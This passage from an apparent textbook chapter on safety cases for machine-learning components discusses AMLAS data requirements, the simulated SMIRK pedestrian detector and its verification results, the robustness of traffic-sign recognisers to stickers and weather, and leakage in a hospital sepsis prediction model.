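The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues supported it with a feasibility analysis and later with simulated driving, but neither shows how many accidents would happen with a detector this accurate. Paterson and colleagues suggest a better starting point in their example of a stop-sign detector. The team first asks how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. It then uses the number of signs on the route and the number of images of each sign to work out how often the detector has to be right.

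They require detection in 95% of images within 80 metres, limit false detections and position errors, and then combine all three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of 0.90. This score ignores distance, as the Bosch engineers showed by comparing a nearby child with a distant pedestrian. Paterson and colleagues therefore want the team to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets the three original requirements. The defeater for this stage remains unresolved until the team does so.

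### From targets to data requirements

A learned component takes its behaviour from data, so the targets must also become requirements on the data. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian detector for road crossings that Gauerhof and colleagues described in 2020. The system requirement is that the detector identifies pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing.

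The detector outputs boxes of pixels, so the team has to define "correct position" in terms of boxes. Each box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The labels in the training and test data must follow the same rule, because a detector trained on loose boxes would learn to draw loose boxes, and a test against equally loose labels would score them as correct. Borg and colleagues adopted this rule for SMIRK and adapted most of their other requirements from the same work.

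AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties, which come from Ashmore and colleagues.

| Property | Meaning | Pedestrian example | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the car and the place where it will drive | Every image shows the road from the position of the car's own camera | Unless the images come from a country whose streets look different |
| Completeness | The data cover the whole operating domain | The images show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | Unless no image shows a person running |
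| Accuracy | The labels are correct | Every box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large | Unless labellers left out the parts of people hidden behind parked cars |
| Balance | Each important group appears often enough | There are enough images of people pushing bicycles | Unless such people are so rare that the model learns little about them |

Completeness quickly becomes impractical. Paterson and colleagues describe the conditions for their stop-sign detector with six features, such as rain, fog and glare, each at three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. They ask for samples of every viable combination.

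A label can be inaccurate even when it follows the labelling rules. In one SMIRK image, a single stray pixel below a pedestrian's arm probably stretched the labelled box far downwards. The detector's smaller box had an overlap of only 0.3 with the labelled one, so the evaluation counted a correct detection as a false positive.

### Too few night scenes in the test set

A data set can meet requirements under all four headings and still contain too few night scenes, as the test set did in the first pedestrian-detector example. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 15% at night (these figures are also invented). A test set with 2% night scenes gives a miss rate of 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 15% = 1.28%. If 20% of encounters on the road happen at night, the miss rate in use is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 15% = 3.8%. If the limit is 2%, the detector would pass the test but exceed the limit on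 the road. It would meet the limit only where fewer than about 7% of encounters happen at night.

Every image in this test set may come from the right camera on the right roads, so the set is relevant. It also contains night scenes and has correct labels. The team can measure the day and night miss rates separately and weight them by the mix it expects in use. Balancing the set would not solve the problem, because equal numbers of day and night scenes would give a miss rate of 8%, which is too high.

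The weighted result depends on how accurately the team has estimated the night miss rate. In a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, only 200 would appear at night, and the detector would miss 30 of them. Even if these 200 cases are independent, the true night miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 21%, which puts the miss rate in use between about 3% and 5%. The team needs more night scenes to narrow this range. It can correct only for conditions it has recorded, so it must also have recorded which scenes are at night.

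### SMIRK's simulated data

Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operating domain as small as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

All the images came from ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. Its catalogue offered eight human figures: three women and three men in casual, business casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenes, which varied the speed, direction and distance from the car. Another 100 scenes showed a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, to test for ghost braking.

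To prevent leakage, the team assigned each figure and shape to only one data set:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

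This split is stricter than keeping each video in one set, because it tests the model on people who do not appear in the training data. But the scenes follow the same scripts, with the same speeds, angles and distances, so verification does not test how the model handles unfamiliar ways of crossing a road.

The split also weakens the claims about completeness and balance. Borg and colleagues compared the mix of men, women and children with Swedish accident statistics, and deliberately included more women than their share of fatal accidents would suggest. But the comparison covers all eight figures together. The training set contains three adults and no children, and the verification set contains one woman, one man and one child.

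### Training and the detector for unfamiliar inputs

The developers set the confidence threshold for accepting a box at 0.448, which gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the validation images. On the internal test data the rate was 0.42%, more than four times the limit. The cylinder was the only shape in the development data, but most of the false positives on the internal test data were cones, so the threshold chosen for cylinders did not work for other shapes.

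Borg and colleagues had expected such problems and added an anomaly detector, a second network whose task is to reject anything unlike the training data. It is an autoencoder, which compresses an image to about 3% of its original size and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the network has practised only on training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If $x_i$ are the $N$ pixel values of the original and $x'_i$ those of the reconstruction, the error is

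$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

SMIRK rejects the detection if $e$ exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number of outliers in the validation set.

The first version examined the whole camera image. It showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not reject the shapes, because a cone on the road changes only a small part of the image. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This made it better at rejecting shapes, but most of the evidence of fog or darkness lies outside that area. The team also switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

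SMIRK's anomaly detector prevents braking when it rejects an object, whereas the environment guard that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed slows or stops the vehicle when the input looks unfamiliar. The detector's purpose is to keep the car from braking needlessly. Once the detector rejects an object in one image, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the scene, so it may not brake at all for a person who looks unusual.

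### Results on the verification data

Engineers from a different company than the one that led the model's development ran the verification tests, on 208,884 images.

| Target | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
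| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the 50-centimetre limit. In the later driving tests, the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, which is fast enough for ten images per second.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The pedestrian detector alone fails the target for false positives, but adding the anomaly detector corrects this. However, the complete component fails the written requirement that at most 1% of five-image sequences contain two or more misses. The measured rate is 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit used in the published results.

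The misses also come in clusters. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in about 2% of the images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, only about 0.4% of the sequences would contain two or more misses.

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the share of images without a pedestrian. Of the 158,066 verification images within 80 metres, only about 5,900 contain no pedestrian, and nearly all the false positives come from these. The pedestrian detector alone therefore reported a person in about 5% of the images that contained none. On a road where most objects ahead of the car are not people, its false-positive rate per image would be much higher than 0.21%.

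### One figure behind most of the new misses

The team also reported results for slices, which are subsets of the data that share a feature such as distance or age. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in the following numbers of images.

| Slice of the verification data | Images | Misses, pedestrian detector alone | Misses, with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
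| From 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 | 45 |
| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Men | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome slice. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where a child covers only a few pixels and the targets no longer apply. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed children in only 0.81% of images. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK missed people who were partly outside the picture in 22% of images.

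Of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly detector adds, all within 50 metres, 2,546 are in the slice for men. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker. The anomaly detector was trained on three people in casual or business clothes, so it probably flagged his work clothes as anomalous.

The three figures went through identical scenes, so each appears in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. The published counts suggest that SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 9% of these. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, and their average miss rate of 3.2% satisfies it, but the rate for the worker alone would exceed it. The requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance should have ruled this out, but it sets no numerical limit.

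These figures also undermine the comparison between men and women. SMIRK missed the man 2,600 times and the woman 87 times, but he wore work clothes and she wore business clothes, so the difference may have nothing to do with gender.

The published observations in the project's log of erroneous behaviour cover partly hidden people, distant children and the anomaly detector's weakness at close range, but not the worker. A reviewer who had written down the defeater "unless the anomaly detector rejects people in unfamiliar clothes" would have had a reason to look at this slice.

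The anomaly detector removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but caused the 2,762 additional misses. This trade-off might still be sensible, since a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian more easily than for ghost braking. But the safety case would have to justify it and address who bears the additional risk.

### Deployment and the changes since 2021

For the last stage, Borg and colleagues connected the component to the simulated car and ran 25 scenes with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. They then repeated the scenes with random changes of up to 10%. The car never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenes, it always braked at the first opportunity but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. One pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second to brake.

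Both collisions count as passed tests because the criterion was that the car starts to brake. This matches the system requirement, which is also about when braking starts, but it means the car can pass every test without avoiding every pedestrian.

The 25 scenes cannot cover every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues state that they do, because six figures and five walking directions already form 30 pairs. The construction worker appears in four scenes and always starts beside the road, although a real road worker might well stand in the middle of it.

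The car braked for him in all four scenes, but four scenes are weak evidence. If the anomaly detector wrongly rejected him in 9% of scenes, it would still accept him in all four 69% of the time.

SMIRK follows the 2021 version of AMLAS, in which the last stage had three activities: integrate the model, test the integration and write the argument. Paterson and colleagues now begin this stage with a log of deployment assumptions, which covers the hardware, the software and the inputs that the model will meet in use. The team checks the real platform against the log before it tests the integration.

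They give the example of a stop-sign detector that has to run on a small computer in the car. Its software stores the model's internal numbers less precisely, which may make the detector worse, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer.

The revised stage also requires monitoring throughout the component's life. Online monitoring checks the component during use and switches to an alternative if the component stops meeting its requirements. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the requirements out of date. For SMIRK, the log would have to include the assumptions of daylight, an empty road and a single pedestrian, and each would need a monitor. The anomaly detector that examined the whole image might have worked as the daylight monitor, but the team replaced it.

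Monitoring lets the team respond to distribution shift, but the doubt stays in the safety case as a residual doubt. The sepsis alarm example later illustrates the various kinds of shift.

### From the simulator to the road

The safety case for SMIRK makes a claim about a simulated car, so the largest defeater doesn't apply. For a real car, the doubt "unless real roads and people differ from simulated ones in ways that matter to the detector" would undercut every test result.

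Part of the difficulty is that Borg and colleagues used the simulator's catalogue of figures to decide which pedestrians belong to the operating domain. The data then match the domain almost by definition, because both come from the same catalogue. The catalogue has no girls or female road workers, but a domain based on real roads would include both.

Borg and colleagues consider the clearest limitation to be the negative examples, the parts of an image that contain no pedestrian. On a real road these include signposts, bushes, shadows and animals. SMIRK's images contain only what someone has scripted, and apart from the scripted movements little changes except the clouds. A low rate of ghost braking in this setting is therefore poor evidence about the rate on a country road with fence posts and deer. They consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

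The simulated pedestrians are also easier to see than real ones. The domain contains nothing to stand behind, so a person counts as partly hidden only when the edge of the image cuts off part of the body. The labels come from the simulator, so SMIRK provides no evidence about how human labelling errors affect a detector.

The radar is a further weakness, because the component looks for a pedestrian only after the radar detects an object. Borg and colleagues gave all the human figures the same radar signature and all the shapes a simple spherical one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests. If a real radar misses a small child, SMIRK never checks the camera image, however good the pedestrian detector is.

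Hawkins and colleagues allow simulated data but require the team to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter for safety. Doing so requires real images for comparison, and SMIRK has none. A team could film real crossings, rebuild the scenes in the simulator and compare the detector's results on both. Close agreement would reduce the doubt for scenes like those it filmed, but dangerous situations, such as a child running in front of a fast car, are the hardest to film.

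Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, and they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. The team would have to train a new model on new data, and the verification results for the current model would not apply to it.

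## A traffic-sign recogniser and small changes to its input

A stop sign means the same thing whether it is clean, dirty, wet or half in shadow. This makes sign recognition a good case for studying brittleness, because changing the picture without changing the sign should not change the output. The safety argument is that the recogniser is robust enough for the road because it accurately reads both clean images and the same images after developers have perturbed them.

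### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known counterexample is physical. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained two networks to classify signs. The first recognised 17 common American signs and got 91% of its test images right. The second, trained mainly on German signs, got 95.7% right. It also correctly classified all but one of 181 stop-sign photographs that the team had taken for a separate check.

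The team then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern they had designed to make a network classify it as a speed limit sign. A passer-by would probably take the stickers for street art. The team photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and filmed it from a car that approached at up to 20 mph.

The first network classified the clean sign correctly from every position. It classified the stickered sign as "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. The second network, with stickers designed for it, classified the sign as "speed limit 80" from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Its confidence was above 0.9 in eight of those positions, so a monitor triggered by low confidence would not have reacted there.

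These results rebut the claim that the two networks are robust, but they don't transfer directly to a car. The team had full access to the networks and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random crops, the first network still misread the sign about 90% of the time, but it output the intended speed limit only about 70% of the time. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method worked on detectors.

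### The same attacks on cars people can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used publicly available networks to design stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Of 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, worked on every drive.

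The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Each combination had only three drives, at 5 mph in bright sunshine. An attack that works on 60% of drives would fail on all three about 6% of the time, so zero successes in three drives is better evidence against reliable attacks than against occasional ones.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. When Wang and colleagues showed such a car a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the car still treated the sign as present until it drove past the spot. To hide a sign from this car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of drives. An attack that makes the car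 detect a sign that is not there has to work only once, so even with a 10% chance at each of the same ten moments, it succeeds on 65% of drives.

The same reasoning applies to mud and rain. Memory makes the car less likely to miss a sign, but it also makes a false sign persist longer, so a safety case needs separate claims about how often the car misses signs and how often it sees false ones.

### Average accuracy under noise and weather

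Most changes to a sign's appearance are not deliberate. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a widely used test for ordinary changes, called ImageNet-C. They took images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 kinds of corruption by computer, such as sensor noise, motion blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. If $f(x)$ is the model's output on image $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $c$ is a corruption from the set $C$, they define corruption robustness as

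$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

This is the model's average accuracy on corrupted images, with each kind of corruption weighted by how often it occurs. The benchmark's summary score instead gives all 15 kinds equal weight, so blur from frosted glass counts as much as fog.

The average can also hide large differences between types of corruption. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, made 55% as many errors on clean images as the older AlexNet. On corrupted images its errors averaged 77% of AlexNet's, ranging from 57% for changes of brightness to 89% for frosted glass. Much of the apparent gain in robustness came from better image recognition in general.

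ImageNet-C omits some changes that matter on the road. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has no occlusions, shifts or rotations, although branches often cover part of a sign and signs can appear at an angle to a car's camera. Adding these changes would not make the benchmark complete. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem because it has no formal description.

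Developers sometimes offer the training method itself as evidence of robustness. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, give a reason for caution. They trained a small network on 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested it with simulated snow and rain. One version used AugMix, a popular method that mixes several simple alterations into the training images. In the heaviest rain this version got 29.7% of the signs right, while the version trained only on clean images got 57.9%. (They combined AugMix with a simpler training objective than its inventors used, which may have weakened it.)

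The AugMix version was also badly overconfident. Its accuracy was 30%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 54.6 percentage points on average. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84%.

The best result in heavy rain, 70.2%, came from a network trained on realistic simulated rain of moderate severity. The same method reached only 62.8% when training used the most severe rain. In snow, however, training on severe snow worked better in severe conditions. Success in one condition is therefore weak evidence about another, so a team has to test each condition it wants to make a claim about.

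### Worst-case search and formal proof

Averages do not rule out a rare change that makes the model fail, so a worst-case search looks for one deliberately. An algorithm starts from a test image and adjusts it step by step, within a fixed limit, to make the model's error as large as possible. Finding a change that alters the output proves that the model is not robust at that image. If the search finds nothing, the team knows only that this algorithm failed with this amount of effort. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks often defeat new defences quickly.

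A formal proof covers every possible change within the limit. The property to prove is local robustness:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a particular test image and $x'$ is any altered version of it. The expression $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change. If $\varepsilon = 8/255$, for example, all the pixel values may change at once, each independently by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Distance can also be measured in other ways, such as by adding up the sizes of the changes over all pixels.

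One way to prove the property is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network can take when the pixels vary within the limit. The calculation ends with a range for each sign's score. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest for any other sign, no permitted change can alter the output. If the ranges overlap, the result may be inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones.

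The condition requires the output to be stable, but not correct. A model that outputs "speed limit 45" for every image always satisfies it. A safety case therefore also needs $f(x) = y$ for the original image.

A search for harmful changes gives an upper limit on the number of images at which a model is robust, and proof gives a lower limit. Suppose a team has 1,000 correctly classified test images. A search finds a harmful change for 300 of them, and a proof rules one out for another 500. The model is then robust at between 500 and 700 of the images. The other 200 are unresolved, and reporting only the search would make the model look robust at all 700.

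| Evidence | What it supports | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under noise and weather | The model gets a stated share of test images right under these changes, in this mix | Unless cars meet other changes, or the same ones in a different mix |
| Worst-case search that finds nothing | This search found no harmful change near these test images | Unless a better search would find one |
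| Formal proof | No change within distance $\varepsilon$ of these test images alters the output | Unless changes on the road are larger than $\varepsilon$ |

All three defeaters undercut the inference from the evidence to the recogniser's behaviour on the road. The defeater for proofs is easy to underestimate because a proof sounds final. With the limit of 8/255, brightening the picture by nine steps puts it outside the neighbourhood the proof covers. Shifting the picture by one pixel does too, since pixels at the edge of a white letter turn red. A black sticker on a white letter changes some pixels by nearly the full range. As *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) explains, an alteration can be very large by these distance measures and still leave the correct label unchanged.

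If the test images are representative of those the recogniser will see on the road, the proportion with a proof estimates the proportion of new images that would have the same protection. But the proof protects only against tiny changes, and an $\varepsilon$ large enough to include snow would also include images in which nobody could recognise the sign.

Network size is another obstacle to using formal methods. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider these methods feasible only for networks of a few thousand neurons, but networks for safety-critical functions usually have millions of neurons and parameters.

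### From synthetic changes to natural ones

Apart from the stickers, nearly all the changes described so far were made by computer. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to such changes carries over to unmodified photographs from a new source. One of the tests with unmodified photographs used ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure for ImageNet. People do about equally well on both sets, but all the models did worse on the new one.

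A model that is better in general usually scores higher on both sets, so comparing the raw scores would not isolate robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new set that ordinary models with the same standard score achieve. If ordinary models that score 80% on the first set score 70% on the second, a model with 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

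Robustness to synthetic corruptions hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, and for robustness to adversarial changes it was −0.05. Training on much larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped on several natural tests, but it helped only a little and not every time. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

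A car's recogniser works on video, so it matters that its answers stay steady from frame to frame. Adversarially trained networks were steadier across neighbouring frames than expected from their standard accuracy. But they were less accurate to begin with, and on one of the two video tests their accuracy on the worst frame was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network without adversarial training.

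Later work on driving scenes looks more encouraging at first. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. They compared the networks' scores under 15 synthetic corruptions with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average scores correlated at 0.759, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models.

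The two studies conflict less than it seems. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, and a generally better network tends to do well on both tests. Taori and colleagues remove that effect. A high correlation also shows only that the networks rank in a similar order on both tests. A safety case needs the failure rate, and even the best network could fail far more often in real fog than in simulated fog.

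The match also depends on the condition:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost was a better guide to real fog than simulated fog was. Night is also hard to simulate for traffic signs. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that signs reflect headlights back and stand out brightly against the dark. Darkening a daytime photograph to simulate night therefore makes the sign dimmer than it would be in a real night image.

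Real differences in lighting can still severely reduce accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with dark and bright photographs of the ten most common German signs, in which ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy after the brightness changed.

### Current perception models

Newer models train on enormous collections of images from the web, the kind of data that Taori and colleagues found most helpful, but this also makes the old tests harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that these collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only show that the model was trained on such changes. They built a replacement test with six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. In a safety case, an ImageNet-C score is now open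 to the defeater "unless the training data contained the same corruptions".

Some driving researchers now use vision-language models, which take both images and text and can answer questions about a scene. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) observes that most evaluations of these models for driving still use clean or narrowly controlled settings. Researchers have begun to test them in harsher conditions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, tests models under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens, using models small enough to be practical in a car, and examines their confidence as well as their accuracy.

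The direction of the errors matters too. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to score road scenes for hazards. Most corruptions made it miss hazards, while covering part of the image caused false alarms. Richards also checked a common proxy metric, the distance a corruption moves the model's internal representation of the image. Some corruptions moved it only a little but still made the hazard decision unstable, so the metric is a poor proxy for those corruptions.

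In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images of 454 kinds of sign. Their tests correspond closely to defeaters. One tests the model on signs from a region left out of the training data, another uses only rare signs, and a third uses images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, as when a sign is far away. CLIP did well on the first two, although results varied between models.

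Zhao and colleagues also enlarged the data by about 30% with altered copies. To prevent leakage, they kept each original in the same set as its copies, but this rule alone does not ensure that two photographs of the same sign stay in the same set.

### Turning a doubt into a test

Sahu and Carlan propose a procedure for finding a model's weak spots before it is used on the road. A team picks a measure of data quality and names the kind of defect it could reveal. If the test data fall short on this measure, the team adds images that fill the gap. It then checks whether the model does worse on the new images, and repeats the process with another measure. A fall in the score counts as a success because it reveals a weakness. In safety-case terms, each named defect is a defeater, and the team uses the new images to test for it.

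One example is a stop-sign recogniser tested on German data. The original test images did not include snow, so the defeater is "unless the recogniser misses signs in snow". Adding synthetic snow to the images raised the miss rate from 3.33% to 32.6%. The signs were the same with and without snow, so differences between them cannot explain the increase, as they might if the snowy images were real photographs.

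Other tests are harder to interpret. Adversarial changes caused the model to report a stop sign in 25.82% of the altered images. Sahu and Carlan also generated images to trigger combinations of activity inside the network that the test set had not, and the model missed 98.33% of the stop signs in these images. That figure means little until someone has checked whether a camera could record such images, and Sahu and Carlan call for a similar check on artificial defects.

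They then added a monitor that rejects inputs that cause unfamiliar activity inside the recogniser. The miss rate was 7.9% among the snowy images it let through. This figure excludes rejected images, but a car that ignores a rejected image has still failed to read the sign. The monitor did little against adversarial changes, and the false-positive rate stayed above 22%.

The second trial used a network that marks railway track in pictures taken from trains and trams. Sahu and Carlan listed labels for the operating domain and counted how many pairs of labels appeared together in at least one image. The data covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%, but the test images included only sunny, rainy and cloudy weather, with no fog. Coverage is measured only against the labels someone has thought to list, and one image is enough to cover a pair.

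Synthetic fog on every image reduced the average overlap between the network's marking and the correct one from 57.68% to 43.87%. Random sensor noise reduced it to below 5%.

A team with results like these could exclude snow and fog from the operating domain, or train the model on images of them and test it again on new ones. It should not treat 32.6% as the miss rate on a snowy road, because the snow was synthetic. Sahu and Carlan altered existing images because their resources were limited, but they expect a real project to collect new ones on a test track or in traffic. In the correlations that Agnihotri and colleagues found, synthetic snow was a fairly good guide to real snow, at least for comparing networks on street scenes, while synthetic fog was a poor guide to real fog. These findings suggest that the railway result needs real photographs more urgently than the stop-sign result.

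## A hospital sepsis alarm: leakage, proxy labels and changing patients

Sepsis is harder to label than a photograph of a stop sign, because doctors often cannot be sure that a patient has it until afterwards, yet they still have to act early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

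Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. It is a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic fitted the weights to records from three health care organisations. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of six or more triggered an alert.

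The safety argument below is a reconstruction of what a hospital has to believe when it switches on such an alarm. It is not a published safety case.

1. In the developer's tests, the model distinguished well between patients with and without sepsis.
2. At this hospital it will therefore warn clinicians before they would have recognised the sepsis themselves.
3. Patients will therefore receive treatment sooner, and fewer will die.

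The second step matters most because an alarm adds little if it only finds patients clinicians are already treating. Epic presents the score as a way to identify hard-to-spot cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The evidence for the first step is a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one hospital stay with sepsis and one without, both at random, and let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be their risk scores. Then

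$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_1 = S_0)$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every stay with sepsis scores higher than every stay without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the score changes during a stay, evaluators usually use its highest value. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI).

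### The alarm at the University of Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

The alarm missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The alarm flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without. When so many alerts are false, clinicians may ignore them, which is called alert fatigue.

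Most of the 843 patients were already receiving antibiotics in good time. The alarm flagged 183 patients with sepsis who were not, about one for every 38 stays it flagged. These are the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

### Inputs that reveal what clinicians suspect

Three years later, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined when the model's correct predictions occur in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each patient with sepsis, they noted when the patient met the formal criteria and when clinicians appeared to start treatment. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises in severe infection, as a sign of treatment. They then calculated the results three times, including fewer of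 the predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the rate among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave clinicians no useful information.

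The likely explanation is leakage through the model's inputs, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order goes into the patient's record and becomes one of the model's inputs, and the risk score rises. If the patient meets the sepsis criteria an hour later, the higher score counts as a correct early prediction, even though the model has only responded to the doctor's suspicion. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so this could have happened often.

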